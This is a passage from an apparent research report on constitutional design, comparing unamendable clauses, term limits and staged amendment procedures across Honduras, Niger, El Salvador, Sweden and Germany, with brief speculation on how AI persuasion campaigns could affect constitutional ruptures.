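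The truth commission found in 2011 that the coup was unconstitutional and that Zelaya was at fault for ignoring the Supreme Court, according to JURIST's *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional* (2011). A separate legal study for the commission found that both sides had probably acted unconstitutionally many times, according to Harvard Law School's *Feldman, Landau and Sheppard recommend constitutional reforms for Honduras*.

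### Whether the clause was the cause or the pretext

In *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, Friedman blames the unamendable clause for the combination of Zelaya's actions and the official response. The truth commission gave a reason such a clause could cause a crisis. A new constitution would replace the unamendable parts too, so calling for an assembly to write one could count as a forbidden proposal even if nobody mentioned re-election. On that reading, Zelaya had no lawful way to ask for a new constitution.

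Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, calls the clause a pretext and notes that Zelaya's opponents also disliked his closeness to Chávez. The decree removing Zelaya supports this. Cassel found that it cited many articles of the constitution but not Article 239, which defenders of the removal brought up later. Mathai (2011) reports in *Recap* that two of the commission's advisers, Noah Feldman and Landau, said the decisions were political and the legal reasons came afterwards. Many of the same politicians welcomed the 2015 ruling that threw out the term limit.

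The clause was more likely a pretext for the coup of 28 June than its cause. Congress was overwhelmingly against Zelaya, so an amendable term limit would hardly have helped him, and he would probably have wanted a constituent assembly anyway. The clause did make a compromise harder, because it made proposing a change to the term limit an offence, and it later gave the coup's supporters a legal argument.

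Most of that harm came from the penalty in Article 239, not from the ban on amendment in Article 374. Ginsburg separates the two and considers bans on proposing or debating a change the more serious concern. Fontana, in *Honduras and Constitutional Democracy*, suggests that people who accept the German view of amendments would tend to side with the Honduran court and army. That goes too far, because Germany's Article 79(3) makes a forbidden amendment void but does not remove the politician who proposed it.

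The lack of an impeachment procedure may also have mattered. Honduras had repealed its impeachment rule in 2003, and the truth commission noted that the country had no formal process for removing a president. Americas Quarterly's *Caudillos Can Be Already Removed from Office in Honduras* argues that the constitution did provide for a special trial of high officials, but the authorities did not follow that procedure. Cassel agrees that a criminal trial before the Supreme Court was the proper remedy. If so, the opposition could have enforced the term limit without breaking the constitution.

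Zelaya's aim is still disputed. Friedman and Fontana both write as if the new constitution was meant to allow him another term, but Landau points out that he never admitted this. Immediate re-election looks unlikely because, according to the Law Library, voters would have decided whether to call an assembly on the same day they elected the next president. The Human Rights Foundation's *The Facts and the Law Behind the Democratic Crisis of Honduras* (2010) describes a faster plan, in which voters would have elected the assembly itself that day. Such an assembly might have met before Zelaya's term ended in January 2010 and claimed power over other institutions, as Venezuela's did in 1999. Neither account proves that he planned this.

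### Niger in 2009 and 2010

Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, won elections in 1999 and 2004, and his second and last term was due to end in December 2009. IIJD's *Niger* explains that the constitution barred any change to the two-term limit, even by referendum. Tandja therefore proposed a new constitution.

Tandja wanted to abolish the term limit and stay in office for at least three more years without an election. The Constitutional Court ruled that a referendum on this plan would be unconstitutional. Tandja then dissolved the court and the legislature, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *"Civilian Coup" Gives President Tandja Absolute Power* reports. The government also imprisoned critics. The new constitution passed on 4 August 2009 with 92% of the vote, according to the official results in CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2009* (2010), but the opposition had boycotted the referendum.

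Soldiers seized Tandja on 18 February 2010 and suspended his constitution. The United Nations, the African Union and the regional bloc ECOWAS condemned the coup, but IRIN (2010) found groups inside Niger that supported the soldiers while calling for elections. Voters approved another constitution that October, and civilians returned to power the next year.

Niger fits the rupture argument better than Honduras does. The clause ruled out amendment, and President Tandja tried to replace the constitution instead, getting rid of the court that stood in his way. The clause probably influenced how he carried out this first rupture, but it explains less about the second, the army's coup. The army moved against him because he had stayed on, and it might have done so even after a lawful amendment. CSIS's *A Counter-Coup in Niger* likewise traces the crisis to his insistence on staying in office.

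The country's history also makes it a poor test. CSIS counted four military coups since independence, and in 2023 soldiers overthrew another president, who was still in his first term. In the Central African Republic, President Touadéra also replaced a constitution to escape an unamendable term limit, and no coup followed.

### Why a flexible rule may be no safer

Burkina Faso had an amendable presidential term limit in 2014. When President Blaise Compaoré tried to change it, protesters burned the parliament building, Compaoré lost power, and the army took over for a time. He was trying to change the limit by lawful means, but the prospect of his staying in office still led to a break with the constitution.

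Elsewhere easy amendment did avoid a crisis, because the president got what he wanted. Dixon and Landau cite a count of fifteen successful changes to African term limits, five of which (in Namibia, Togo, Gabon, Cameroon and Djibouti) passed by procedures similar to those for ordinary laws. If a constitution is amended whenever a leader wants, there will be few ruptures over term limits, but it will not limit the leader either. Rigid clauses can also last without trouble. Friedman observes that the guarantee of equal votes in the US Senate has caused almost no conflict in more than two hundred years.

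Supporters of absolute clauses can add that a leader who breaks with the constitution loses legitimacy. Since 2000, nearly all leaders have tried to look lawful, which suggests that they take this loss seriously. An explicit ban makes a breach easier for citizens and foreign governments to recognise. Tandja lost American aid when his original mandate expired, and the army removed him two months later. In Honduras, however, sanctions did not restore the elected president, and ordinary citizens suffered much of the harm from the lost aid. Sanctions may not deter a politician who expects others to suffer that harm.

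How much a leader loses by obeying a rule may matter more than how rigid the rule is. A president who leaves office gives up power and privileges, and may face prosecution. Dixon and Landau think a guaranteed pension, staff and security make it easier to leave, though a later government can take these away. A promise of immunity would make leaving easier still, but it could also protect a president who had committed crimes.

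Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, argue that powerful groups support action outside the constitution when they feel threatened by whoever holds power. Rules that restrain majorities can reassure these groups and so make a constitution last longer. Their argument is nearly the reverse of the claim that rigid clauses provoke ruptures. It also fits Honduras, where the people who broke the constitution feared what the president might do with an assembly.

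All of this evidence concerns term limits, which force a leader out of office. A clause protecting the separation of powers threatens a leader less. If a court annulled the imaginary amendment on decrees and judges, the president would stay in office and could run again if the constitution allowed it. The risk that such a clause would provoke a coup or other break with the constitution is therefore probably lower than the cases of Honduras and Niger suggest, although no direct comparison confirms this.

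### Softer limits and emergency exits

Dixon and Landau would ban consecutive terms but let presidents return after a break, so leaving office would not end their careers. About 15% of presidential and semi-presidential systems have such a ban.

A simple calculation explains the incentive. Suppose another term is worth 1 to a president, a failed attempt to stay costs 1, and the attempt has a two-thirds chance of success, roughly the rate that Versteeg and colleagues found. The expected value of trying is then

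2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

Under a lifetime ban, leaving office is worth 0 to the president, so the president tries to stay. Under a ban on consecutive terms, leaving is worth the chance of winning a later term, so the president does better to obey if that chance is above one in three. These values are invented, and an old or unpopular president would have less reason to wait.

Ecuador is the most encouraging case. After street protests in 2015, President Rafael Correa agreed to delay the amendment abolishing term limits, which kept him out of the 2017 election. Dixon and Landau think he very likely expected to return, but his successor restored the limit. Russia shows the risk of a softer limit, since Vladimir Putin left the presidency in 2008, kept much of his power as prime minister and came back in 2012. Constitution drafters could also make the softer limit unamendable. Marsteintredet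 notes that Honduras did this in its 1957 constitution, which barred only immediate re-election, but a stricter constitution replaced it in 1965.

Another proposal would let a unanimous or nearly unanimous legislature change an otherwise unamendable clause. With a threshold of 95% in a chamber of 200, eleven opponents could block a change. None of the majorities in Hungary in 2010, El Salvador in 2021 or Bangladesh in 2008 came close to 95%. The threshold would have to be a share of all members, or a government could reach it by jailing its opponents. Even then, one party could win almost every seat if its opponents boycotted an election.

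An exit this narrow would answer the complaint that founders should not bind later generations forever, but it would do little to prevent a rupture, because a leader with 70% of the seats still could not use it. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, mention less extreme protections, such as higher supermajorities and restrictions on timing. They also criticise the Honduran constitution for providing no way to replace it entirely. A regulated route to a new constitution seems more useful against ruptures than a near-unanimity requirement. Ecuador's president had such a route in 2025, and his plan for an assembly ended when voters rejected it.

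### Whether AI makes rupture cheaper

Research on coups and term limits has not dealt with AI, so the answer is an inference. AI persuasion mainly makes votes easier to win, but under an absolute clause no number of votes can legally make the forbidden change. A leader who has just won a large majority, however, may be less willing to accept a court's refusal than one who never had the votes.

Suppose 100 leaders want to abolish the checks on their power. Thirty of them can win an amending majority without AI, and 36 can with it. If the checks are amendable, AI adds six lawful takeovers. If they are unamendable, and one in six leaders with a majority responds to a court ruling against them by trying force, AI raises the number of attempted ruptures from five to six. These figures are invented and leave out captured courts, but they illustrate how AI could make ruptures more frequent without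 making any single one easier. An unamendable clause could still be worth having, since in this example it would stop 30 of the 36 leaders.

How hard it is for a government to break with the constitution depends largely on who resists. Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance defeated most of the failed attempts to stay in office, while courts rarely did. A government could use AI to reduce that resistance by justifying the break or discouraging people from protesting. The opposition could use AI to bring out protesters, but a government that controlled the main messaging service could prevent that and so make the break easier.

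Persuasion matters less in the first hours of a coup. The Honduran army put Zelaya on a plane early on a Sunday morning, before either side could have campaigned about it. At that stage, how hard a coup is to carry out depends on whether soldiers obey, and AI would change that far more by replacing some soldiers than by persuading voters.

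## Amendments that must survive an election

An absolute ban on amending a clause can push a determined leader towards breaking the constitution, and it stops later citizens from correcting the founders' mistakes. Staged amendment reduces both problems by requiring parliament to approve an amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes. A majority can change even the core of the constitution, but only after facing voters under the old rules.

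### Two votes in Sweden and the Netherlands

Sweden's constitution consists of four "fundamental laws", all amended by the same procedure. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), an English translation of the main one, requires the Riksdag, the single-chamber parliament, to approve an amendment twice in identical wording, with an election in between. The proposal must first reach the chamber at least nine months before that election, unless five-sixths of the constitutional committee agree to an exception. A government therefore cannot easily surprise voters with an amendment just before they vote.

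A third of the Riksdag's members can call a referendum on the pending amendment, held on the same day as the election. The referendum can only defeat the amendment, and only if most participants vote No and the No votes exceed half of the valid votes in the election. Otherwise the new Riksdag still has to decide, so a Swedish leader could not use a referendum victory to bypass parliament as de Gaulle did in France.

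Under the old rule, a simple majority was enough at both votes, although Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, notes that Swedish parties traditionally sought broad agreement. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to a stricter rule. From April 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment at the first vote and two-thirds at the second, Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*. The new rule passed by 284 votes to 61, according to Teige (2026) in *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*. That is more than two-thirds of the 349 seats (233), so the amendment met the threshold it sets for later ones.

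In the Netherlands, both chambers first pass a law by ordinary majority declaring that they will consider an amendment. The lower house elected after this law is published then takes up the proposal, and both chambers must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Dutch government defends the two-thirds requirement as a way to ensure broad and lasting support. As in India, opponents who stay away make the threshold easier to reach, whereas Sweden's new rule counts all members.

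### Harder procedures for the most important rules

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Landau and Dixon, 2018) recommends making most of a constitution fairly easy to amend and keeping the hardest procedures for a few parts. Kenya does this by requiring a referendum for amendments on ten subjects. In Ghana, amending the "entrenched provisions", which include fundamental rights, involves advice from the Council of State, a referendum, ratification by parliament and the president's assent.

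Sweden considered making some constitutional provisions harder to amend than others and rejected the idea. Ruotsi reports that several bodies consulted on the reform objected to requiring a two-thirds majority even for minor technical changes. The government replied that all the fundamental laws should have equal standing, and that it is extremely difficult to say which provisions deserve more protection. The Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party in parliament, took up the criticism, arguing that the new threshold could hold up urgent reforms. In October 2025 the Riksdag refused their request for a referendum, and a year later they voted against the reform.

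A democratic minimum core partly answers the government's second point, because it singles out the rules that a party could change to avoid losing the next election. But in a tiered system, someone must still decide which tier an amendment belongs to. In 2014, Ecuador's Constitutional Court let the legislature abolish presidential term limits through the easier procedure, without a referendum. Landau and Dixon consider tiered designs promising, but found that courts and voters often enforce the tiers imperfectly. Sweden's uniform rule is clumsy, but under it a captured court can't assign an amendment to an easier tier.

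### Constraining one-time majorities

Rogers and Bisarya offer a general principle for choosing among these designs. A majority that has won only one election should be free to carry out its policies but not to change the democratic core. It may change the core only after voters re-elect it, which shows that its support has lasted. They oppose slowing down government in general, since voters who see nothing getting done may turn to the leaders most likely to attack democracy.

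The intervening election is a fair test only if the government cannot change the electoral rules by statute beforehand, so a staged procedure needs to cover the electoral law as well as the constitution. In Hungary, Fidesz rewrote the electoral system in 2011 and kept its two-thirds majority by a single seat in 2014. If a staged procedure had covered both, the party would have had to face voters under the system of 1989. It might still have won, but it could not have improved its chances by changing the rules first.

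Rogers and Bisarya also discuss devices that do not need two parliaments, such as a delay that a minority can trigger. In Sweden, ten members can force a twelve-month pause on bills affecting certain fundamental rights. Poland's Senate, which the opposition controlled from 2019, could hold a bill for 30 days, and it used the time to get opinions from the Venice Commission and to mobilise the public. In Colombia, opponents of President Uribe had no formal right to delay a referendum, so they stalled it by using loopholes in parliamentary procedure and deliberately creating irregularities, much as governments do when they attack democracy. Public support for the referendum fell from 81% in July 2002 to 46% the following January.

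Another device is to require some opposition votes, as Thailand's constitution does by requiring 20% of opposition members to consent to an amendment. This tests agreement between parties more directly than a supermajority does, because a governing party can win two-thirds of the seats by itself. However, the number of votes needed falls as the opposition shrinks.

Constitutions can also delay the benefit of an amendment. Under the US constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election. Haiti's constitution goes further by denying any benefit from an amendment to the president in office when it passes. A rule like Haiti's would have removed Uribe's personal reason to seek a third term. It would be less effective against the imaginary amendment on decrees and judges, since a president could hand the new powers to a loyal successor.

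### El Salvador's missing election

Article 248 of El Salvador's constitution used to be much like the Swedish rule. Under the old wording, reported in El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024), half plus one of the deputies had to approve an amendment, and the "following Legislative Assembly" had to ratify it by two-thirds. The text did not, however, require an election after the first vote.

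Voters chose a new assembly in February 2024, but it did not take office until 1 May. On 29 April, the outgoing assembly approved a change to Article 248 itself. President Nayib Bukele's party had already won 54 of the 60 seats in the incoming assembly (International IDEA, 2024). The party therefore knew before proposing the change that it had the votes to ratify it, and voters had no chance to respond between approval and ratification.

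The new text kept the old procedure but added a faster one, in which a single assembly can approve and ratify an amendment if three-quarters of the deputies vote for ratification. The incoming assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025. The faster procedure requires 45 of the 60 deputies, and AP's *El Salvador's Congress clears hurdle to speed constitutional reforms* (2025) reports that the party and its allies held 57 seats.

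The assembly used the faster procedure on 31 July 2025 to allow indefinite re-election. According to El Salvador Now's *From term limits to no limits* (2025), approval and ratification together took three hours and 47 minutes. In the same session, the assembly lengthened the presidential term to six years and abolished the second round of presidential elections. The revised Article 248 still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election, but Bukele's party had already captured the court that could have enforced that prohibition.

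Given Bukele's popularity, the old procedure would probably have delayed him rather than stopped him. A proposal approved in July 2025 would have had to wait for the assembly elected in 2027. Opponents would have had well over a year to campaign against it, and voters would have known what their votes might lead to. Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) likewise warns that the change drastically cut the time for debate.

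### Germany's outgoing parliament

Germany's Basic Law does not require an election between votes on an amendment, and an outgoing parliament keeps its full powers until the new one meets. In the election of 23 February 2025, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, seven short of two-thirds. In the old Bundestag they held 520 of 733 seats, above the 489 needed for two-thirds.

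On 18 March 2025, Germany's outgoing Bundestag amended the Basic Law with more than 510 votes, a week before the new Bundestag met. The amendment exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing and allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The Bundesrat agreed three days later. Opponents had asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the Bundestag vote, but the court refused.

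Supporters could argue that Germany urgently needed to spend more on defence, that rival parties and most state governments backed the amendment, and that it concerned money rather than the democratic core. It was therefore much less troubling than El Salvador's under Rogers and Bisarya's principle. But voters had just given over a third of the seats in the new parliament to Alternative for Germany and the Left, which were not part of this agreement, and the old parliament passed the amendment before the new one could meet.

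The next outgoing majority might use the same weeks to change the rules on the Constitutional Court. A ban on amending the core between election day and the new parliament's first meeting would prevent that, and it would delay amendments by only a few weeks.

### Making the amendment rule protect itself

A constitution is easy to amend if the rule for amending it is easy to change. In Israel, changing the protected section on Jerusalem takes 80 votes, but 61 votes can repeal the rule that requires 80. El Salvador's amendment rule was better because it also applied to changes to the rule itself, but Bukele's party could satisfy it without an intervening election and then immediately use the easier procedure that replaced it.

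Better drafting would have closed both gaps. The Swedish and Dutch constitutions require an election after the first decision, so an assembly elected before that decision cannot give the second approval. A constitution could also bar a parliament that ratifies an easier amendment rule from using it. El Salvador's assembly could then have ratified the new Article 248 in January 2025, but only the assembly elected in 2027 could have used the faster procedure. With both rules in place, a party would have had to win two elections after the first vote to remove a safeguard and then exploit its absence.

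Sweden's new threshold for constitutional amendments also applies to the article that sets it, so a later government with 51% of the seats cannot lawfully restore the old threshold. No wording can protect the threshold against a captured court.

### An AI campaign that fades or continues

No study has tested staged amendment against AI persuasion, so the only evidence of its value is indirect, from persuasion experiments. The main argument is that a chatbot conversation's effect on voters mostly fades within months, while a seat won with the help of such conversations lasts until the next election. A parliament can therefore amend the constitution with a majority that voters no longer support.

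Suppose a party has 49% support in a country with proportional representation, where a simple majority can amend the constitution. Just before an election, an AI campaign adds two points, the most favourable result in the earlier illustrations. If the effect halves every two months, the party's support after *t* months is

49 + 2 × (1/2)^(t/2).

After six months a quarter of a point is left, and after a year almost nothing. This roughly matches the measured long-term decay, though the experiments found a faster drop in the first month. The table compares a party that campaigns with AI only once to one that does so again before the second election.

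| Month | Event | One AI campaign | Repeated AI campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First election | 51%: wins a majority | 51%: wins a majority |
| 12 | First vote in parliament | Passes, with public support back at 49% | Passes, with public support back at 49% |
| 48 | Second election | 49%: loses the majority | 51%: keeps the majority |
| 49 | Second vote in parliament | Fails | Passes |

Without staging, the amendment would have become law in month 12 in both cases. With staging, the result depends on whether the party can repeat its campaign at the second election. It probably can if the government has spent the four years taking control of the main messaging service, but probably not if the opposition has matched its tools and reach by then.

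Such a government would not have to wait for the election either. If it campaigned every month and each round worked as well as the first, the gains would accumulate until support immediately after a round stood almost seven points above where it started:

2 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 6.8.

In the formula, 0.707 is the share of the effect that remains after one month. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the measured effect fades faster at first and people may tire of hearing the same argument. But control of the channel could make a temporary effect last, and it would then count as sustained support in the election.

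Staging alone therefore protects well against a leader who wins once with a new technique, but poorly against one who uses the interval to capture the media, as Poland's government largely did in one term. Requiring a two-thirds majority at the second vote helps much more, at least under proportional representation, because even seven extra points would leave the party in the example at 56%. Where single-member districts exaggerate a lead, 56% of the vote could win two-thirds of the seats.

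### The cost in speed

How long a staged amendment takes depends mostly on when in the parliamentary term it starts. Karpmyr lists three Swedish amendments that passed their second vote on 4 November 2026. Their first votes were in June 2023, May 2024 and October 2025, so the waits ranged from 13 months to more than three years. A week later the Riksdag approved amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association less than six months after their first vote (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026). The Sweden Democrats had feared that a stricter rule would hold up reforms including the citizenship and association changes. Both passed under the old rule, and the election between the votes did not delay them much.

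The Dutch procedure has been far slower. *Prohibition on constitutional review by the judiciary in the Netherlands* describes a 2002 proposal to let courts review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. The proposal passed its first reading but never completed the second, and the lower house declared it lapsed in 2018. Under a change in Staatsblad's *Wet van 6 juli 2022, houdende verandering in de Grondwet* (2022), a proposal now lapses if the house elected after the first reading does not decide on it. This prevents proposals from staying open for decades after a first approval, but it also lets a government end a proposal by not scheduling a vote.

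In Germany, a staged rule for all amendments would have postponed the extra defence borrowing until after the next regular election, due in 2029. It would also have delayed the protection for the Constitutional Court that parliament passed in December 2024 until a second vote in the new Bundestag, where the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens would have needed seven more votes to pass it. Tiers would have avoided the delay to borrowing, since borrowing limits do not belong to the democratic core, but would not have solved the problem for the court's protection.

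Some emergencies make an election impossible. Rogers and Bisarya criticise the Central African Republic's unamendable term limit because the pandemic threatened to prevent an election before the president's term ended, though the country did vote in December 2020. A rule requiring amendments to survive an election would have been no more useful, since the country could not have extended the term without first holding the election it was trying to postpone.

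Rogers and Bisarya suggest a faster route for urgent changes. An amendment to the core could pass either in two successive parliaments or immediately, if the majority includes a set share of the opposition. The German package of 2025 would have qualified for the immediate route because the Christian Democrats, then the largest opposition party, voted for it. But in El Salvador, where only three of the 60 deputies sat outside the governing bloc, a 20% requirement would have been met by one opposition vote. A constitution that offers the immediate route should therefore also require a minimum number of opposition votes, such as a tenth of all seats in parliament, and make the amendment wait for an election if the opposition is smaller than that.

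## Statistical evidence on unamendable clauses and democratic survival

Individual cases can show how an unamendable clause held or failed, but not whether such clauses usually help. Germany has had one since 1949 and is still a democracy. Honduras and Niger also had them, and in both countries soldiers removed the president. Finding out whether the clauses usually help requires comparing many countries, which researchers have hardly attempted. *Topografie van de weerbare rechtsstaat* (Manenschijn, Rijpkema and Bruintjes, 2024), a review for the Dutch interior ministry, found only one quantitative study of unamendable clauses, by Gutmann and Voigt. The review started with about 900 studies available in October 2023 and kept about 30 that had passed peer review and used quantitative methods to test a constitutional safeguard against democratic decline (Manenschijn, 2026, *Towards a theory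 of militant constitutionalism*).

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Countries do not adopt unamendable clauses at random. Drafters who have just escaped a dictatorship have the strongest reason to want one, and their countries are probably among the most likely to lose democracy again. The evidence for this is indirect. By Roznai's count, unamendable provisions are most common in constitutions written from 1989 onwards, when many countries were leaving authoritarian rule. Manenschijn and colleagues report a similar finding by Ginsburg and Versteeg, that countries with little respect for the rule of law are the most likely to proclaim it in their constitutions.

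If fragile countries do adopt unamendable clauses more often, a simple comparison could make a useful clause look harmful. The table shows 200 hypothetical countries, where the clause lowers the risk of losing democracy whether a country is fragile or stable.

| | With the clause | Of these, lose democracy | Without the clause | Of these, lose democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile countries | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
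| Stable countries | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All countries | 80 | 25 (31%) | 120 | 28 (23%) |

Countries with unamendable clauses do worse overall only because most of them were fragile to begin with. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure fragility, but some threats that worry drafters, such as an ambitious general, seldom appear in datasets.

Deterrence is even harder to count, because a clause that deters a leader leaves no attempt to record. An article by Elkins, which Manenschijn lists, groups "hardened" term limits with party bans as ways of stopping an autocrat in advance. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to overstay but said he never pursued it because he knew it would fail. Versteeg and colleagues mention Rawlings and, reasonably, do not count this as an attempt. Their data will also miss any leader whom a clause deters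 from trying.

### Sixty attempts to overstay

Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 presidential terms that were due to expire between 2000 and August 2018. Each term is a separate case, so Álvaro Uribe counts twice, for 2006 and 2010. For each country, they used news reports and scholarship to establish whether the president tried to stay in office, how, and with what result. They counted a formal step, such as introducing an amendment, as an attempt. They judged less formal efforts by whether the president took concrete steps and whether these caused unrest.

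They found 60 attempts. They write that about a third of presidents tried, but 60 out of 234 is 26%. In six of the 60, the change would have helped a past or future president, not the one in office.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
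| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Twelve of the 15 amendments that failed met resistance the president had not expected. In Paraguay in 2017, for example, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved the amendment. Then an opposition party called its supporters onto the streets, journalists and the Catholic Church objected, and protesters burned part of the Congress building. Cartes gave up the plan, announcing this first in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción.

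In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against the amendment. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court that stopped an attempt, while Niger's court tried to and failed. A regional court helped defeat one president who had tried to get a limit reinterpreted. Courts more often helped the president, playing some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

The twelve-to-one ratio exaggerates the advantage of popular resistance over courts. Judges usually rule on an amendment only after the legislature has passed it, so they never see the ones that protesters have already stopped. They also need a legal ground to annul an amendment, and many constitutions don't provide one. A fairer comparison is between the Colombian ruling and the 25 amendments that succeeded. One in 26 is still a poor record, but it doesn't show how many of those courts were both independent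 and entitled to intervene.

All sixteen attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the most powerful presidents sought abolition and the less certain ones asked for one more term. The difference in success rates therefore does not show that seeking abolition is safer. A comparison between absolute and amendable limits would have the same problem if only unusually strong leaders challenge the absolute ones.

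The data end too early to include the presidents of El Salvador and the Central African Republic, who both overstayed.

### The one test of unamendability

Gutmann and Voigt studied 1,262 "leadership spells", or unbroken periods in office under one head of government, in 157 countries between 1950 and 2015. The average spell lasted about six years. They used V-Dem's expert ratings of how far the executive respects the constitution, and compared the year before each leader took office with the year before that leader left. They counted improvements as no change because they wanted to explain decline.

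They then tested whether the rating fell less under constitutions with any of eleven features, including unamendable provisions. They controlled for the starting rating, how the leader came to power, how long the leader governed, and whether the country was a democracy. Across all countries, unamendable provisions made no detectable difference. In high-income countries, compliance was less likely to decline under constitutions with such provisions, and this result differed significantly from the one for low-income countries.

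The measure of unamendability is crude, as Gutmann and Voigt acknowledge. It records only whether a constitution puts any provision beyond amendment. Germany's protection of the separation of powers therefore counts the same as France's protection of the republican form of government. India and Colombia would count as having no unamendable provisions, because judges created their limits on amendment. Hein, in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, maintains that the vast majority of entrenchment clauses aim to protect essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law. But Hein also counts clauses that only make amendment harder, and the "essentials" include much besides the separation of powers.

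A measure this broad can hide a real effect. Suppose that 40% of leaders undermine the constitution where there is no unamendable clause, that a clause on the separation of powers cuts this to 20%, and that other clauses do nothing. If a quarter of all clauses are the useful kind, the average rate in countries with a clause is

1/4 × 20% + 3/4 × 40% = 35%.

A researcher would need about 1,500 leaders in each group, more than twice Gutmann and Voigt's whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hypothetical rates of 35% and 40%. Detecting a difference between 20% and 40% would take only about 80 in each group. The failure to find a general effect is therefore weak evidence against a well-drafted clause.

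A government can also respect its constitution while weakening democracy. Hungary's government after 2010 changed the constitution first and could then act within it, so an expert might rate it as fairly compliant even as it weakened the courts. An unamendable clause could even worsen a country's rating, because a leader who made the same changes despite the clause would be violating the constitution.

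The result for rich countries may be a coincidence. Gutmann and Voigt tested eleven features in eight subgroups of countries and leaders, which makes 88 estimates, and then split the data again by continent. If none of the features had any effect, about four of the 88 estimates would still be statistically significant at the 5% level. Gutmann and Voigt had expected constitutional safeguards to work better in richer countries, which makes coincidence less likely. But in those same countries, constitutional protection of press freedom was associated with a greater risk of decline, and they suggest that political agitators might abuse the freedom. A reader who doubts that protecting the press damages a constitution has the same reason to doubt the benefit attributed to unamendable clauses.

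Repeating the analysis with the rules in force before each leader took office hardly changed the results. This check accounts for leaders who write unamendable clauses themselves, as Sheikh Hasina's government did in Bangladesh, but not for other differences between rich countries with and without such clauses.

They also found that compliance was more likely to decline where the constitution let the head of state issue decrees alone, but only in countries that lacked an independent judiciary or had been democratic for less than ten years. The imaginary two-sentence amendment on decrees and judges would give the head of state this power and remove the judiciary's independence. This finding is also a correlation, but it is what one would expect from the way decree power and control over judges work together.

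### Whether amendment rules matter at all

Researchers have studied ordinary amendment procedures much more than unamendable clauses, and they disagree about whether harder procedures lead to fewer amendments. Manenschijn and colleagues count five studies that found fewer amendments under harder procedures and five that found no significant relationship. Ginsburg and Melton analysed 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal rules never had a statistically significant effect. They put more weight on "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about how routine or drastic it is to amend the constitution.

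Tsebelis replies that hard procedures do keep amendments rare, though easy ones don't necessarily make them frequent. Suppose ten countries with hard procedures each pass one amendment a decade, and ten with easy procedures each pass anywhere from none to twenty. The hard procedure clearly matters, but an easy one is a poor predictor of how often a country will amend its constitution. This explains much of the disagreement and gives some support to unamendable clauses, the extreme case of a hard procedure.

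Fewer amendments do not necessarily protect democracy, though, since a blocked leader may replace the constitution instead. Studies suggest that constitutions last longest when they are amended at a moderate rate, which Lutz put at about one amendment a year and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton at about one every two years. This is a reason to keep an unamendable clause short, so that politicians can still change everything else. But these studies don't directly measure whether democracy survives, since a constitution can also last a long time under an autocrat.

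The evidence on courts is also mixed. Several studies found little or no link between judicial review and a constitution's lifespan. In Latin America, Negretto found that countries with stronger review replaced their constitutions less often, while Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola found the same pattern for specialised constitutional courts but not for judicial review in general.

*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines a more specific rule, whether the two chambers of a legislature vote on an amendment together or separately, and how it affects compliance with presidential term limits. It covers countries that became democratic in the "third wave", which began in the 1970s. The rule could determine whether an amendment passes. Suppose a president's party holds 240 of 300 seats in the lower house and 45 of 100 in the senate, and an amendment needs a two-thirds majority. If the chambers vote together,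 the party has 285 of 400 votes, or 71%, which is enough to pass it. If they vote separately, the party falls 22 votes short in the senate.

### Figures from before AI campaigns

Gutmann and Voigt's data end in 2015 and those of Versteeg and colleagues in 2018, before any government could use chatbots to hold persuasive conversations with millions of voters. The success rates in these studies therefore cannot predict how often leaders with that ability would succeed. The reasons leaders failed may be a better guide. Versteeg and colleagues explain the unexpected resistance partly through what Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people under social pressure claim to support a ruler they privately dislike. A president who believes them proposes an amendment and discovers the opposition only when a small protest grows into a mass movement.

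AI might prevent some of these miscalculations, though this is an inference that can't be tested with either dataset. A government that could analyse private messages or chatbot conversations might learn how much support it had before it proposed anything. It could then campaign first, choose another method, or drop the idea.

Suppose six of the twelve presidents who met unexpected resistance had foreseen it. If all six had then overcome it, 31 of the 40 amendments would have succeeded, or 78% instead of 63%. If they had decided not to try, 25 of 34 would have succeeded, or 74%. The success rate rises in both cases, but more presidents stay in power only in the first. Anyone who updates the count for the years of AI campaigning should therefore report the number of presidents who overstay as a share of expiring terms as well as of attempts.

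## Why rulings depend on the officials who carry them out

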